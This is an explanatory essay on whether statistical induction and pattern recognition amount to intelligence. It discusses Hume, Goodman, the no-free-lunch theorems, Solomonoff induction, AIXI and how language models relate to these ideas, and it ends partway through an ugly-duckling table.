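# Whether statistical induction and pattern recognition amount to intelligence, and why the definition of intelligence is contested

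## What do induction, clustering and intelligence mean, and what is disputed?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs adjust themselves to data instead of following rules written entirely by a programmer. These programs find patterns in the examples they have seen and apply them to new ones. Some researchers hold that this ability is what intelligence is, in both machines and people. Others consider it one part of intelligence, or a basic skill that pigeons also have. The disagreement spans philosophy, psychology, animal research and computer science, and the participants often use the same words in different senses.

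Much of the current argument is about neural networks and large language models. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. A training program adjusts the strengths of the connections little by little until the outputs fit the data. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further with feedback and rewards.

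Intelligence can be provisionally defined as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, which is roughly how Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) understand general intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and the choice of one can decide in advance whether statistical induction counts as intelligence. A PhD student's notes on an argument with his adviser, on the website soumik-kanad, show how easily definitions can settle such a dispute. The student's hypothesis was that statistical systems, meaning those that only learn the probability distribution of their data, cannot be intelligent. His adviser pointed out that companies use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push language models towards less probable ideas. The student answered that such a model was no longer purely statistical,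 which saved his hypothesis only by narrowing the meaning of "statistical".

### Five words for learning from cases

**Induction** is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher Leah Henderson uses David Hume's example of inferring that a piece of bread will nourish us because similar-looking bread has done so before. The conclusion can be false even if every observation was correct. In deduction, by contrast, if it is true that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, then Socrates must be mortal. Induction is statistical when it rests on frequencies or probabilities, as when a baker uses sales from the last twenty Mondays to decide how many loaves to bake next Monday.

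**Pattern recognition** means assigning a new case to a known kind or regularity based on its features, as when someone recognises a friend's handwriting on an envelope. Computer scientists often use the term more widely. Adaptive Agents' *Induction and AI* opens with the series B123A, A231B, B312A, A123B and asks for the next entry. Most readers see that the outer letters swap places while the digits rotate, and answer B231A, although they have probably never seen the series before. In this wider sense, recognising a pattern and predicting what comes next are nearly the same act. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) makes the link formal by reducing classification to sequence prediction. If a sequence alternates pictures with their labels and ends with a new picture, classifying that picture means predicting the next item. This is one reason why "induction", "prediction"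 and "pattern recognition" are so often used interchangeably in the debate.

**Clustering** is sorting unlabelled cases into groups by similarity. For example, someone is clustering if they put buttons that look alike into piles without being told what the piles should be.

**Associative learning** strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, responses and outcomes through experience. For example, a dog learns to run to the door when its lead jingles. In the simplest mathematical version, the link has a strength between 0 and 1, and each walk that follows a jingle moves the strength a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards 1. If the fraction is one fifth, the strength goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. A jingle without a walk moves it a fifth of the way back towards 0. The steps are larger when the outcome is more surprising, so psychologists call this error correction.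 In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) modelled how pigeons learn categories using error correction and one other mechanism, the spread of a learned response to similar stimuli.

**Generalisation** is doing well on cases not encountered during learning. Teachers test for it by setting problems that use a familiar concept but differ from those in the lesson. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a scale of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible position does not generalise, because nothing new can turn up. An image classifier that learns from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs and then sorts new photographs generalises to near cases. A household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise further. At the far end of the scale, a learner handles tasks that share only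 abstract features with earlier ones and require a new rule or skill.

### Six flowers

In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published measurements of 150 irises from three species. Here are six of them, with petal sizes in centimetres.

| Flower | Petal length | Petal width | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | setosa |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | setosa |
| C | 4.7 | 1.4 | versicolor |
| D | 4.5 | 1.5 | versicolor |
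| E | 5.1 | 1.9 | virginica |
| F | 5.6 | 1.8 | virginica |

Clustering the flowers ignores the last column. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of groups, say two, and takes any two flowers as the initial centres. It assigns every flower to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. Starting from A and C, the method puts A and B in one group and the other four in the second, and it stops there. Starting from C and F, it first groups A and B with C and D, which is a poor grouping, but the next round corrects this and the result is the same. The two measurements separate setosa very clearly. They do not by themselves show that the remaining four flowers belong to two species, and in Fisher's full set versicolor and virginica overlap.

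Classification uses the last column. One simple method averages the petal measurements of each species, which gives 1.45 by 0.20 for setosa, 4.60 by 1.45 for versicolor and 5.35 by 1.85 for virginica. It then assigns any new flower to the nearest average. Each assignment is an induction, whether or not it is correct. A flower measuring 4.9 by 1.5 lies 0.30 from the versicolor average and 0.57 from the virginica average, so the method correctly labels it versicolor. Another flower in Fisher's set measures 5.0 by 1.7. It lies 0.47 from versicolor and 0.38 from virginica, so the method wrongly labels it virginica, when it is a versicolor with rather large petals.

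### The procedure and the system it produces

People often use the word "algorithm" for both the learning procedure and the trained system. In the flower example, the learning procedure is to average each species and then assign flowers by distance. The trained system is three pairs of numbers and the rule for using them. The same procedure applied to coins or tumours would produce a different system.

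With neural networks the gap is much wider. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes backpropagation, the usual training procedure, as a long series of small adjustments to the connection strengths, each in a direction that improves the score. This procedure can be explained in a paragraph, but the resulting network may hold billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from the procedure what they jointly compute. So "learning algorithms only find correlations" could describe how a system was trained or what the trained system does, and each claim needs its own evidence.

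Chollet has a related complaint about chess. People have to learn the game, so playing it well is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program, however, may have got its skill entirely from its programmers. Chollet thinks the program's play then shows the programmers' intelligence, and that people who credit the program confuse the process of intelligence with the artefact it produced.

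### The sceptical argument

The case against equating pattern-finding with intelligence often goes by way of animals. In steps:

1. Learning algorithms group cases by similarity and extend regularities from old cases to new ones.
2. Simple animals do this too.
3. Those animals have little intelligence.
4. So grouping and extending are not enough for much intelligence.
5. So learning algorithms are not intelligent or, more cautiously, if they are, grouping and extending is not what makes them so.

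The bolder conclusion in step 5 requires that a trained system only groups and extends, but step 1 does not include the word "only." If the system also does something else, it might be intelligent for that reason, and only the cautious conclusion follows.

The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche made an early version of this argument about neural networks in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). He described them as fitting functions to data, without a model of the world or any reasoning, and remarked that animals could also do the tasks they had mastered by then. Eagles see better than any laboratory system, cats navigate better than self-driving cars, dogs react to speech and parrots imitate it. Someone objected that no animal plays Go, the board game at which the program AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo combined a neural network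 with search and other techniques that were decades old.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a 2026 essay by the psychologist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, uses pigeons for a somewhat different purpose. Pigeons that had learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without could do the same with new photographs, but the three writers deny that this implies abstraction or flexible reasoning. They use the example to show that impressive behaviour can come from a process quite unlike the one we would assume in a person. Darwiche could compare performances and find the machines no better than the animals. That comparison no longer holds, because language models have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, as the three writers acknowledge.

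The same facts can lead someone to doubt step 3 or step 4 instead. University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) describes modern AI as having "supercharged the simple associative processes of the pigeon brain". If so, those processes can do more than people usually assume. The Iowa laboratory that studies pigeon learning calls this the associative learning paradox in *Resolving the Associative Learning Paradox*: associative learning powers amazing feats of AI, yet people consider it a simple and limited form of learning.

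### Four claims inside "amounts to"

The claim that induction amounts to intelligence can mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Identity: induction and intelligence are the same thing | A clear case of either without the other |
| Sufficiency: whatever does induction well enough is intelligent | An excellent inductive learner that is plainly not intelligent |
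| Necessity: nothing is intelligent without induction | An intelligent being or machine that never infers beyond what it was given |
| Foundation: the other abilities grow out of induction or run on it | Central abilities that arise and work without it |

Writers shift between these claims. The Adaptive Agents essay calls pattern recognition "the hallmark of intelligence" and adds that its author would have liked to call it AI, which comes close to equating the two. The essay's supporting reason is that learning, planning and analogy are connected to pattern recognition or depend on it, but this bears mainly on the foundation claim.

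Sceptics deny that induction is sufficient for intelligence, and much depends on what counts as doing it "well enough". The computer scientist Alona Fyshe (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, considers a simple regression model, which fits a line through a cloud of data points. The model stores information, learns, and generalises to new points, but it seems wrong to call it intelligent because it can do only one task. This is a fair objection to the idea that any induction at all suffices, but it leaves open whether enough induction, over enough kinds of material, would. Refuting that possibility would require finding something that intelligent beings can do and that no amount of statistical learning can achieve. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) proposes flawless formal reasoning as a candidate, because it aims to be right in every case and a low average error rate is not enough.

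Fyshe defends a version of necessity. She says that an intelligent system must have memory, learning, generalisation and adaptability, but that having all four does not guarantee intelligence. A machine that works by pure deduction from rules its makers supplied would be a counterexample if it counted as intelligent, but Chollet would not call it intelligent.

The foundation claim is the hardest to test. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) asserts necessity in its title, but its thesis is that the core of AI "is, and has always been, statistical". That thesis is about how people have built machines, and it could be true even if some other intelligence had a different basis. Lake and colleagues take the opposite view of humans, arguing that people think fundamentally by building causal models, which they use to explain what they see, imagine what might have happened and plan. In this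 view, pattern recognition plays a supporting role, mostly by making those inferences fast. They point out that infants already know that objects persist and are solid, and understand that other people have goals. But they leave open whether infants are born with this knowledge or learn it early. The foundation claim may depend on the answer, because if infants get their first models by induction, the importance of causal models in human thought doesn't count against it.

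### Process or capacity

Some people think of intelligence as a kind of process, and others as a capacity that shows in results. Suppose two students hand in the same correct proof, but one worked it out over a weekend and the other remembered it from a book. People who hold the process view would feel that only the first proof showed intelligence. Those who hold the capacity view would rather give both students ten more problems and see how they do.

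Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, take the capacity view. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they weigh increasingly demanding evidence, from ordinary conversation through olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems to revolutionary discoveries, rather than looking for a single decisive test. They argue that we judge one another in the same way. The first description of intelligence, as achieving many goals in many environments, is also closer to the capacity view.

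*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) presents the process view that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. The paper calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their processes match on seven features, including repeated trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty, and judgement about which problems deserve attention. A brain and a computer could match on these without running the same algorithm. The paper's example of merely weak equivalence is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits those choices when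 experimenters remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use their meaning.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. A questioner in the same piece objects that intelligence is surely a capacity, and that what Chollet calls a process must be the acquiring of skills. The questioner has a point, because Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Although he calls intelligence a process, a tester can estimate this efficiency from results, by asking how much prior knowledge and practice the system needed. Richardson and colleagues, by contrast, need to know how the system did the work.

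The strength of the sceptical argument depends on whether intelligence is a process or a capacity. If it is a process, it matters a great deal whether a pigeon and a language model learn in the same way. If it is a capacity, the same mechanism could produce very little of it in a pigeon and a great deal in a machine with far more data and computing power, so the pigeon's limited intelligence would be little evidence of the machine's.

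## Why might good prediction be the core of intelligence?

If one mechanism can produce a little intelligence in a pigeon and much more in a machine, what could it produce with unlimited computing power? In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what the best possible predictor would be under that condition. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, later added a way of choosing actions and argued that the result was the most intelligent agent possible. Their work is probably the best case for putting prediction at the centre of intelligence, and it is precise enough to check.

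### Programs as hypotheses

A computer can store any series of observations as a string of 0s and 1s, so a predictor has to give probabilities for the next digit. Solomonoff treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the string. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) assigned each string a starting probability according to the lengths of the inputs that make such a machine print it. There are many universal Turing machines, and choosing one as the reference machine is rather like choosing a programming language.

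A program that is n bits long gets the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. One reason to use this weight is that it equals the chance of producing the program at random. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, imagine feeding the machine random noise, with each bit chosen by a coin toss. The chance of producing a given ten-bit program this way is 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand.

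After that, the method is ordinary Bayesian updating. When a digit arrives, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the digit. A program that was certain of a different digit drops to zero weight. The forecast for the next digit is the average of the remaining programs' forecasts, weighted by their current weights. A program that fits the data always keeps some weight, however long it is.

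Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with lengths invented for illustration. "Alternate" prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever and takes five bits to write, so it starts with weight 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. "Fair coin" assigns every digit a probability of ½ and takes three bits, so it starts with weight 2⁻³, or 1/8. ("Fair coin" is a probability rule, not a program that prints one string, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the versions of the theory based on programs and on probability rules agree up to a constant factor.) Now suppose we observe the string 0101010101. "Alternate" assigned each digit a probability of 1, so its weight stays at 2⁻⁵. The weight of "fair coin" halves with each of the ten digits, falling to 2⁻¹³. The odds are now 2⁸, or 256 to 1, in favour of "alternate". The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore 256/257 plus half of 1/257, or about 0.998.

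| Digits seen | Odds of "alternate" to "fair coin" | Probability given to the correct next digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 256 to 1 | 0.998 |

Before the first digit, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.6, which is 0.4 short of certainty. If the string alternates forever, these shortfalls add up to only about 1.37. Solomonoff's predictor also has a limited total shortfall for every string that some program can print. The limit is K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the string, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If that program is five bits long, the limit is about 3.5.

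The average over all programs gives the observed string at least the probability that its true program contributes, which is 2^(−K). So the product of the digit-by-digit probabilities never falls below 2^(−K). A product of infinitely many probabilities can stay above a fixed positive number only if the probabilities approach 1.

When the source is random, the predictor learns the true probabilities instead of the outcomes. With a fair coin, its estimate settles near ½. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the guarantee for this case, which is that the complexity of the true probability rule limits the total squared error. These results assume only that the rule behind the data is computable, meaning that some program could calculate it. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a string made from every 74th binary digit of π. A person would find the pattern very hard to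 spot, but Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn it.

### Prediction as compression

The same calculation can also be expressed in terms of code length. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely symbols and long ones to unlikely symbols, and the ideal length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits. A digit with probability ½ takes one bit. After the ten alternating digits, a 0 would take about 0.003 bits and an unexpected 1 would take nine.

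Sending those ten digits using "fair coin" takes thirteen bits, three to name the hypothesis and ten for the digits. Using "alternate" takes only the five bits needed to name the hypothesis, which saves eight bits. The odds in favour of "alternate" are exactly 2⁸, or 256, to one, so finding the more probable hypothesis is the same task as finding the shorter message.

Developers usually train language models to lower a score that adds up −log p for each piece of text that came next, where p is the probability the model gave it. A lower score means that the model could be used to store the same text in fewer bits. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Delétang and colleagues argued in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024) that modelling language is equivalent to finding the shortest description of the training data. Rathmanner and Hutter credit Solomonoff with the earlier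 insight that induction and compression are essentially the same problem. However, a network with billions of parameters is itself a long description. The minimum message length principle, an earlier method of choosing between hypotheses, accounts for this by counting the size of the model as well as the size of the compressed data.

Compression can also cluster files by similarity. Two files are similar if having one makes it easier to describe the other, and an ordinary compressor can estimate how much easier. Rathmanner and Hutter report that researchers used this general measure of similarity to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA alone, and to build a tree of more than 50 languages showing their common roots. But a file compressor, like Fyshe's regression model, does too narrow a job to seem intelligent.

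Human intelligence tests also reward prediction. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) considers the question of what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. An answer of 58 is marked wrong because test-takers are expected to use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the picture that continues a series of shapes, work in the same way. Solomonoff's weights express this preference for simplicity as numbers.

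### Adding goals and actions

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be "nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making". Hutter explains, in an abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), that decision theory shows how to choose well when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities when they are not.

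Hutter called the combination AIXI. It is a mathematical definition of an agent, and nobody could build it exactly. At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things are going. AIXI's hypotheses are programs for environments, so each one predicts what would follow from any action the agent might take. AIXI weighs them as Solomonoff did, updates the weights using everything that has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

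Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game shows why a decision requires a goal as well as a forecast. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the probabilities of no heads, one and two are ¼, ½ and ¼, so the best guess is one. Suppose instead that a correct guess of two heads paid five dollars. The forecast would be the same, but the best guess would be two, because it would earn $1.25 on average, while a guess of one would earn 50 cents.

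Which agent does better also depends on how much a reward now is worth compared with a reward later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns while it tries things out, and 1.0 per turn after that. The first agent is ahead after 100 turns, with a total of 90 to 36, but the second is ahead after 1,000 turns, with 936 to 900.

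Legg and Hutter turned this framework into a measure called universal intelligence, one of several rival definitions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a general version of the formula. With Solomonoff-style weights it reads:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, provided that AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. A program that can only play chess scores well in a tiny part of the sum and poorly in the rest.

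Legg and Hutter's ambitious formal theory of intelligence is built on induction, but it doesn't equate the two. They deliberately included goals in their definition. They allow that an agent without goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical effect. A defender of prediction can reply that AIXI, the theory's ideal agent, does all its learning by induction and only has to calculate which action to take from the results. This reply supports the claim that induction is the foundation of intelligence, but not the claim that they are the same thing.

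Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, takes a similar position in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, brains and even life. He draws on an older hypothesis in neuroscience that brains evolved to predict the future, and on his experience with language models, which gained surprisingly general abilities by learning to predict the next word. In December 2026 he remarked that he had stressed prediction too much. Judging by AIXI, this correction seems fair, since even an unlimited predictor needs a goal and a way of choosing actions.

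### A good predictor can be a bad agent

Leike and Hutter found that the decision part of AIXI can go badly wrong while its predictions remain good. They describe a reference machine on which one hypothesis has a very short program, so AIXI gives it a large weight from the start. The hypothesis is that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed routine, but the agent gets zero reward forever if it departs from that routine. If the routine brings reasonably high reward, AIXI keeps to it and never sees the evidence that would show the hypothesis is false.

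Suppose the agent earns a point for every digit it predicts correctly, and the routine gets only every third digit right. AIXI will keep to the routine and earn a third of the points, although guessing at random would earn half. Its estimate of what its own behaviour will earn becomes more and more accurate, but it never learns what other behaviour would have earned.

Tailoring the reference machine also undermines the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. An AIXI agent built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the measure's weights. Solomonoff's predictor is less sensitive to this choice, because changing the reference machine changes its number of errors on a string by no more than a constant, however long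 the string.

Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are contrived, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. They describe an attempt by the physicist Markus Müller to find a stable ranking of universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another. He found that no such ranking exists.

A better remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, which approaches the best possible performance on average whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has to try actions that it calculates are probably very harmful or dangerous. Acting intelligently includes deciding how much to risk in order to learn, and better forecasts from the same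 experience do not settle that decision. This is stronger evidence against the identity claim than the presence of a reward in the formula.

### Does the ideal apply to real learners?

Even for pure prediction, the choice of reference machine can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose "alternate" took 25 bits on some machine instead of five, while "fair coin" still took three. After 0101010101, the odds would be 4,096 to 1 in favour of the coin, and the predictor would give a probability barely above ½ that the next digit is 0. It would need 30 digits to reach the confidence it reached after ten in the original example. The constant in the theorem does not grow with the length of the string, but it can be arbitrarily large, and real learners often have to decide from little data.

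Rathmanner and Hutter respond by giving the predictor background knowledge first. If it has already seen a large body of scientific observations, a short new string extends a very long one, and the choice of machine should matter little. This is plausible and resembles how people use experience. It also means that good performance on short problems comes partly from the earlier data.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, questions how much the theory supports Occam's razor. The guarantee of eventual success requires every hypothesis to start with some weight, but it doesn't require shorter programs to get more. If "alternate" and "fair coin" swapped weights, the predictor would still learn the alternating string. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a related objection to universal intelligence. It endorses the link between intelligence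 and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The preference for simplicity may still be a good one, but the guarantee of eventual success doesn't justify it.

The predictor is also uncomputable. Applying it exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print the observed string, and no general procedure can identify all the programs that run for ever without printing it. Adaptive Agents describes a way round this for a limited set of programs. Shane Legg showed in 2006 that a computer can recognise every pattern in a restricted class, but the recognising program must be at least as complex as the most complex program in the class, so a more capable recogniser can always be built.

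The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more general obstacle in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a binary string by running the predictor at each step and writing down whichever digit it gives the lower probability. A computer can produce this string because it can run the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct digit more than an even chance. So every predictor we can build fails on some pattern that a program can generate. If the human brain is computable, people have such blind spots too. Putnam's argument rules out a universal learner, but a learner could still be very intelligent without being universal.

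Rathmanner and Hutter think an unreachable ideal can still be useful. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would be unbeatable. No computer could do this, but programs that searched part of the way became good enough to beat the world champion. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's ideal offers comparable guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable reference machine and a limit on computing time. All such approximations lose the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and the theory does not show which of them will do better in the short run. The practical record so far gives him some support. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), earlier theoretical work on universal induction did not lead directly to practical methods for training large networks.

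### Do neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction?

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, works far better than many people expected, and some researchers think Solomonoff's theory helps explain why. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss an intuitive version of the argument. Lucius compares the settings of a network's connection strengths to programs. A simple function requires only a few connection strengths to have particular values and leaves the rest free, so many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. If training picked at random among the settings that fit the data, it would usually produce a simple function.

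There is some evidence for the first half of this. Sterkenburg describes how Mingard and colleagues (2025) gave small networks random settings and looked at the resulting functions. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, and the probabilities roughly followed a formula like Solomonoff's, with complexity measured by a standard compression algorithm. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who trained several kinds of network on the output of random programs. Transformers, the kind used in large language models, did best, although they did worse on strings of unfamiliar lengths. It also cites Wan and Mei (2025), who found that further training helped a model more on examples it had predicted poorly. Bayesian updating would produce this pattern, but almost any learner improves most where it has the most room to improve.

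Kaarel and Dmitry object to the second half. Training moves in small steps from wherever the network is, rather than picking a solution at random, so it may never reach a simple solution that no gradual path leads to. Their example is the parity problem, in which someone secretly chooses some of the inputs, and the correct output is 1 if an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. A little algebra finds the chosen inputs from a modest number of examples, but networks struggle because a nearly right guess does no better than a bad one. Solomonoff's predictor would not have this trouble, because a short program can compute the rule. Dmitry adds that a network that already had some grasp of language and logic might solve the problem by a longer route. Lucius accepts that his argument was a simplified first sketch.

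Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, tested the idea on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted digits in strings from a known set of 177,591 programs. The test relies on the fact that a weighted average of hypotheses can never do much worse than any one of them. This fact also limits the errors of Solomonoff's method. If a simple method that counts how often each digit has appeared starts with a weight of one tenth, the average can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. All 26 models fell further behind. After 24 digits the best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

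The researchers chose the weight of one tenth, and a true Solomonoff predictor might give the counting method less weight at the start. Over 256 digits, the gap for the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for an average with a smaller weight. For the other models the gap kept growing, which is much harder to reconcile with the theory. Zenil and colleagues do not extend their verdict to the leading systems, Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical because those systems also build explicit models such as programs. They accept that a language model may learn real algorithms, but deny that learning to predict the next word is enough by itself to produce Solomonoff induction.

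*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Transformers and Solomonoff's predictor both predict the next symbol, but by different means, and the guarantee for one does not automatically apply to the other. Sterkenburg would say the label matters less than the details. Every learner a computer can run must favour some patterns over others, as the no-free-lunch theorems make precise. He finds Mingard's result interesting because it identifies one such preference in networks, and he wants to know which kinds of data suit that preference.

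## Can data alone tell a learner which patterns matter?

Computer scientists use "inductive bias" as a neutral term for whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation when several fit the data equally well. This bias can come from a programmer, from evolution or from earlier experience. Philosophers and mathematicians have found several reasons why no learner, human or machine, can learn from data without one.

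### Bread, eggs and emeralds

The oldest argument comes from Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asks what entitles us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us. We can see the colour of bread and feel its texture, but we cannot perceive what in it feeds us, so we have to assume that things that look alike will go on behaving alike.

Hume considers two ways of proving this assumption. A purely logical proof fails because denying it involves no contradiction. We can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. An argument from experience fails too, because we can infer that nature will stay regular from its past regularity only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

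Hume thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he concluded that the step from past to future does not rest on reasoning. According to Millican's *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, scholars still disagree about exactly what Hume was trying to prove.

Hume also observed that nothing is as alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. We rely on a resemblance only after a long run of trials, and Hume could not see what reasoning would draw a conclusion from a hundred similar cases that it could not draw from one. A follower of Solomonoff can reply that a hundred cases shift the weights of the hypotheses further than one does. But the hypotheses need weights before the first case is observed, so those initial weights cannot come from the cases.

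The twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem of induction harder by showing that even if we accept that the future will resemble the past, we still have to decide in what respect. He invented the word "grue". Suppose a thing is grue if it is green and examined before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. If every emerald examined so far is green, every one is also grue, so the observations fit both patterns perfectly. But if we extend the green pattern, we will expect an emerald dug up in 2030 to be green, and if we extend the grue pattern, we will expect it to be blue.

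Goodman argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He was answering the objection most people raise, that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. A thing is "bleen," the reverse of grue, if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green." They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

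Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many earlier predictions. This is a sensible reason to prefer "green", but it comes from the history of the people making the prediction, not from the emeralds. Solomonoff's preference for short programs doesn't settle the matter either, because the choice of reference machine determines which of the two hypotheses is shorter.

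### Why every learner averages one half

Suppose two switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen three of the four possible settings. The lamp was off with both switches down, and on with only the left or only the right switch up. The rule "on if at least one switch is up" fits these observations and predicts that the lamp will be on when both are up. The rule "on if exactly one switch is up", which is how many staircase lights work, fits them equally well but predicts that the lamp will be off.

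The lamp could respond to the four settings in sixteen ways. Two of them agree with what the learner has seen, one with the lamp on in the last setting and one with it off. If all sixteen are equally likely, either guess about the last setting has an even chance of being right.

A learner that has seen only the first two settings has four possibilities left for the other two. If it guesses "on" for both, it gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, which averages one out of two. Any other pair of guesses gets the same four scores in a different order. A learner that tosses a coin also averages one out of two, and so does one that always predicts the opposite of what past results suggest.

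*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Averaged over all possible problems of sorting things into two classes, every learner classifies 50% of unseen examples correctly. Computer scientists call this a no-free-lunch theorem, because a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. A second version, which doesn't average over problems, shows that for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly, much as Putnam could construct a string to defeat any computable predictor.

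The first theorem depends entirely on averaging over all possible labellings as if they were equally likely. That amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided each label, so the labels the learner has seen carry no information about the rest. This is a strong belief that there is nothing to learn, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. The theorem gives no reason to think the belief is true, though Hume could not prove it false.

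### The ugly duckling

A learner that only groups similar things, without making predictions, also needs a bias, because judging similarity requires one. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed this in a result known as the ugly duckling theorem.

Two swans and a duckling stand in a line. Swan 1 is white and first, Swan 2 is white but not first, and the duckling is neither. Any description divides the birds into those that fit it and those that don't. There are eight ways to divide them, because each of the three birds can either fit or not.

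| Description | Swan 1 | Swan 2 | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and not white | no | no | no |
| First | yes | no | no |
| White but not first | no | yes | no |
| Not white | no | no | yes |
| White | yes | yes | no |
| First or not white | yes | no | yes |
| Not first | no | yes | yes |
| White or not white | yes | yes | yes |

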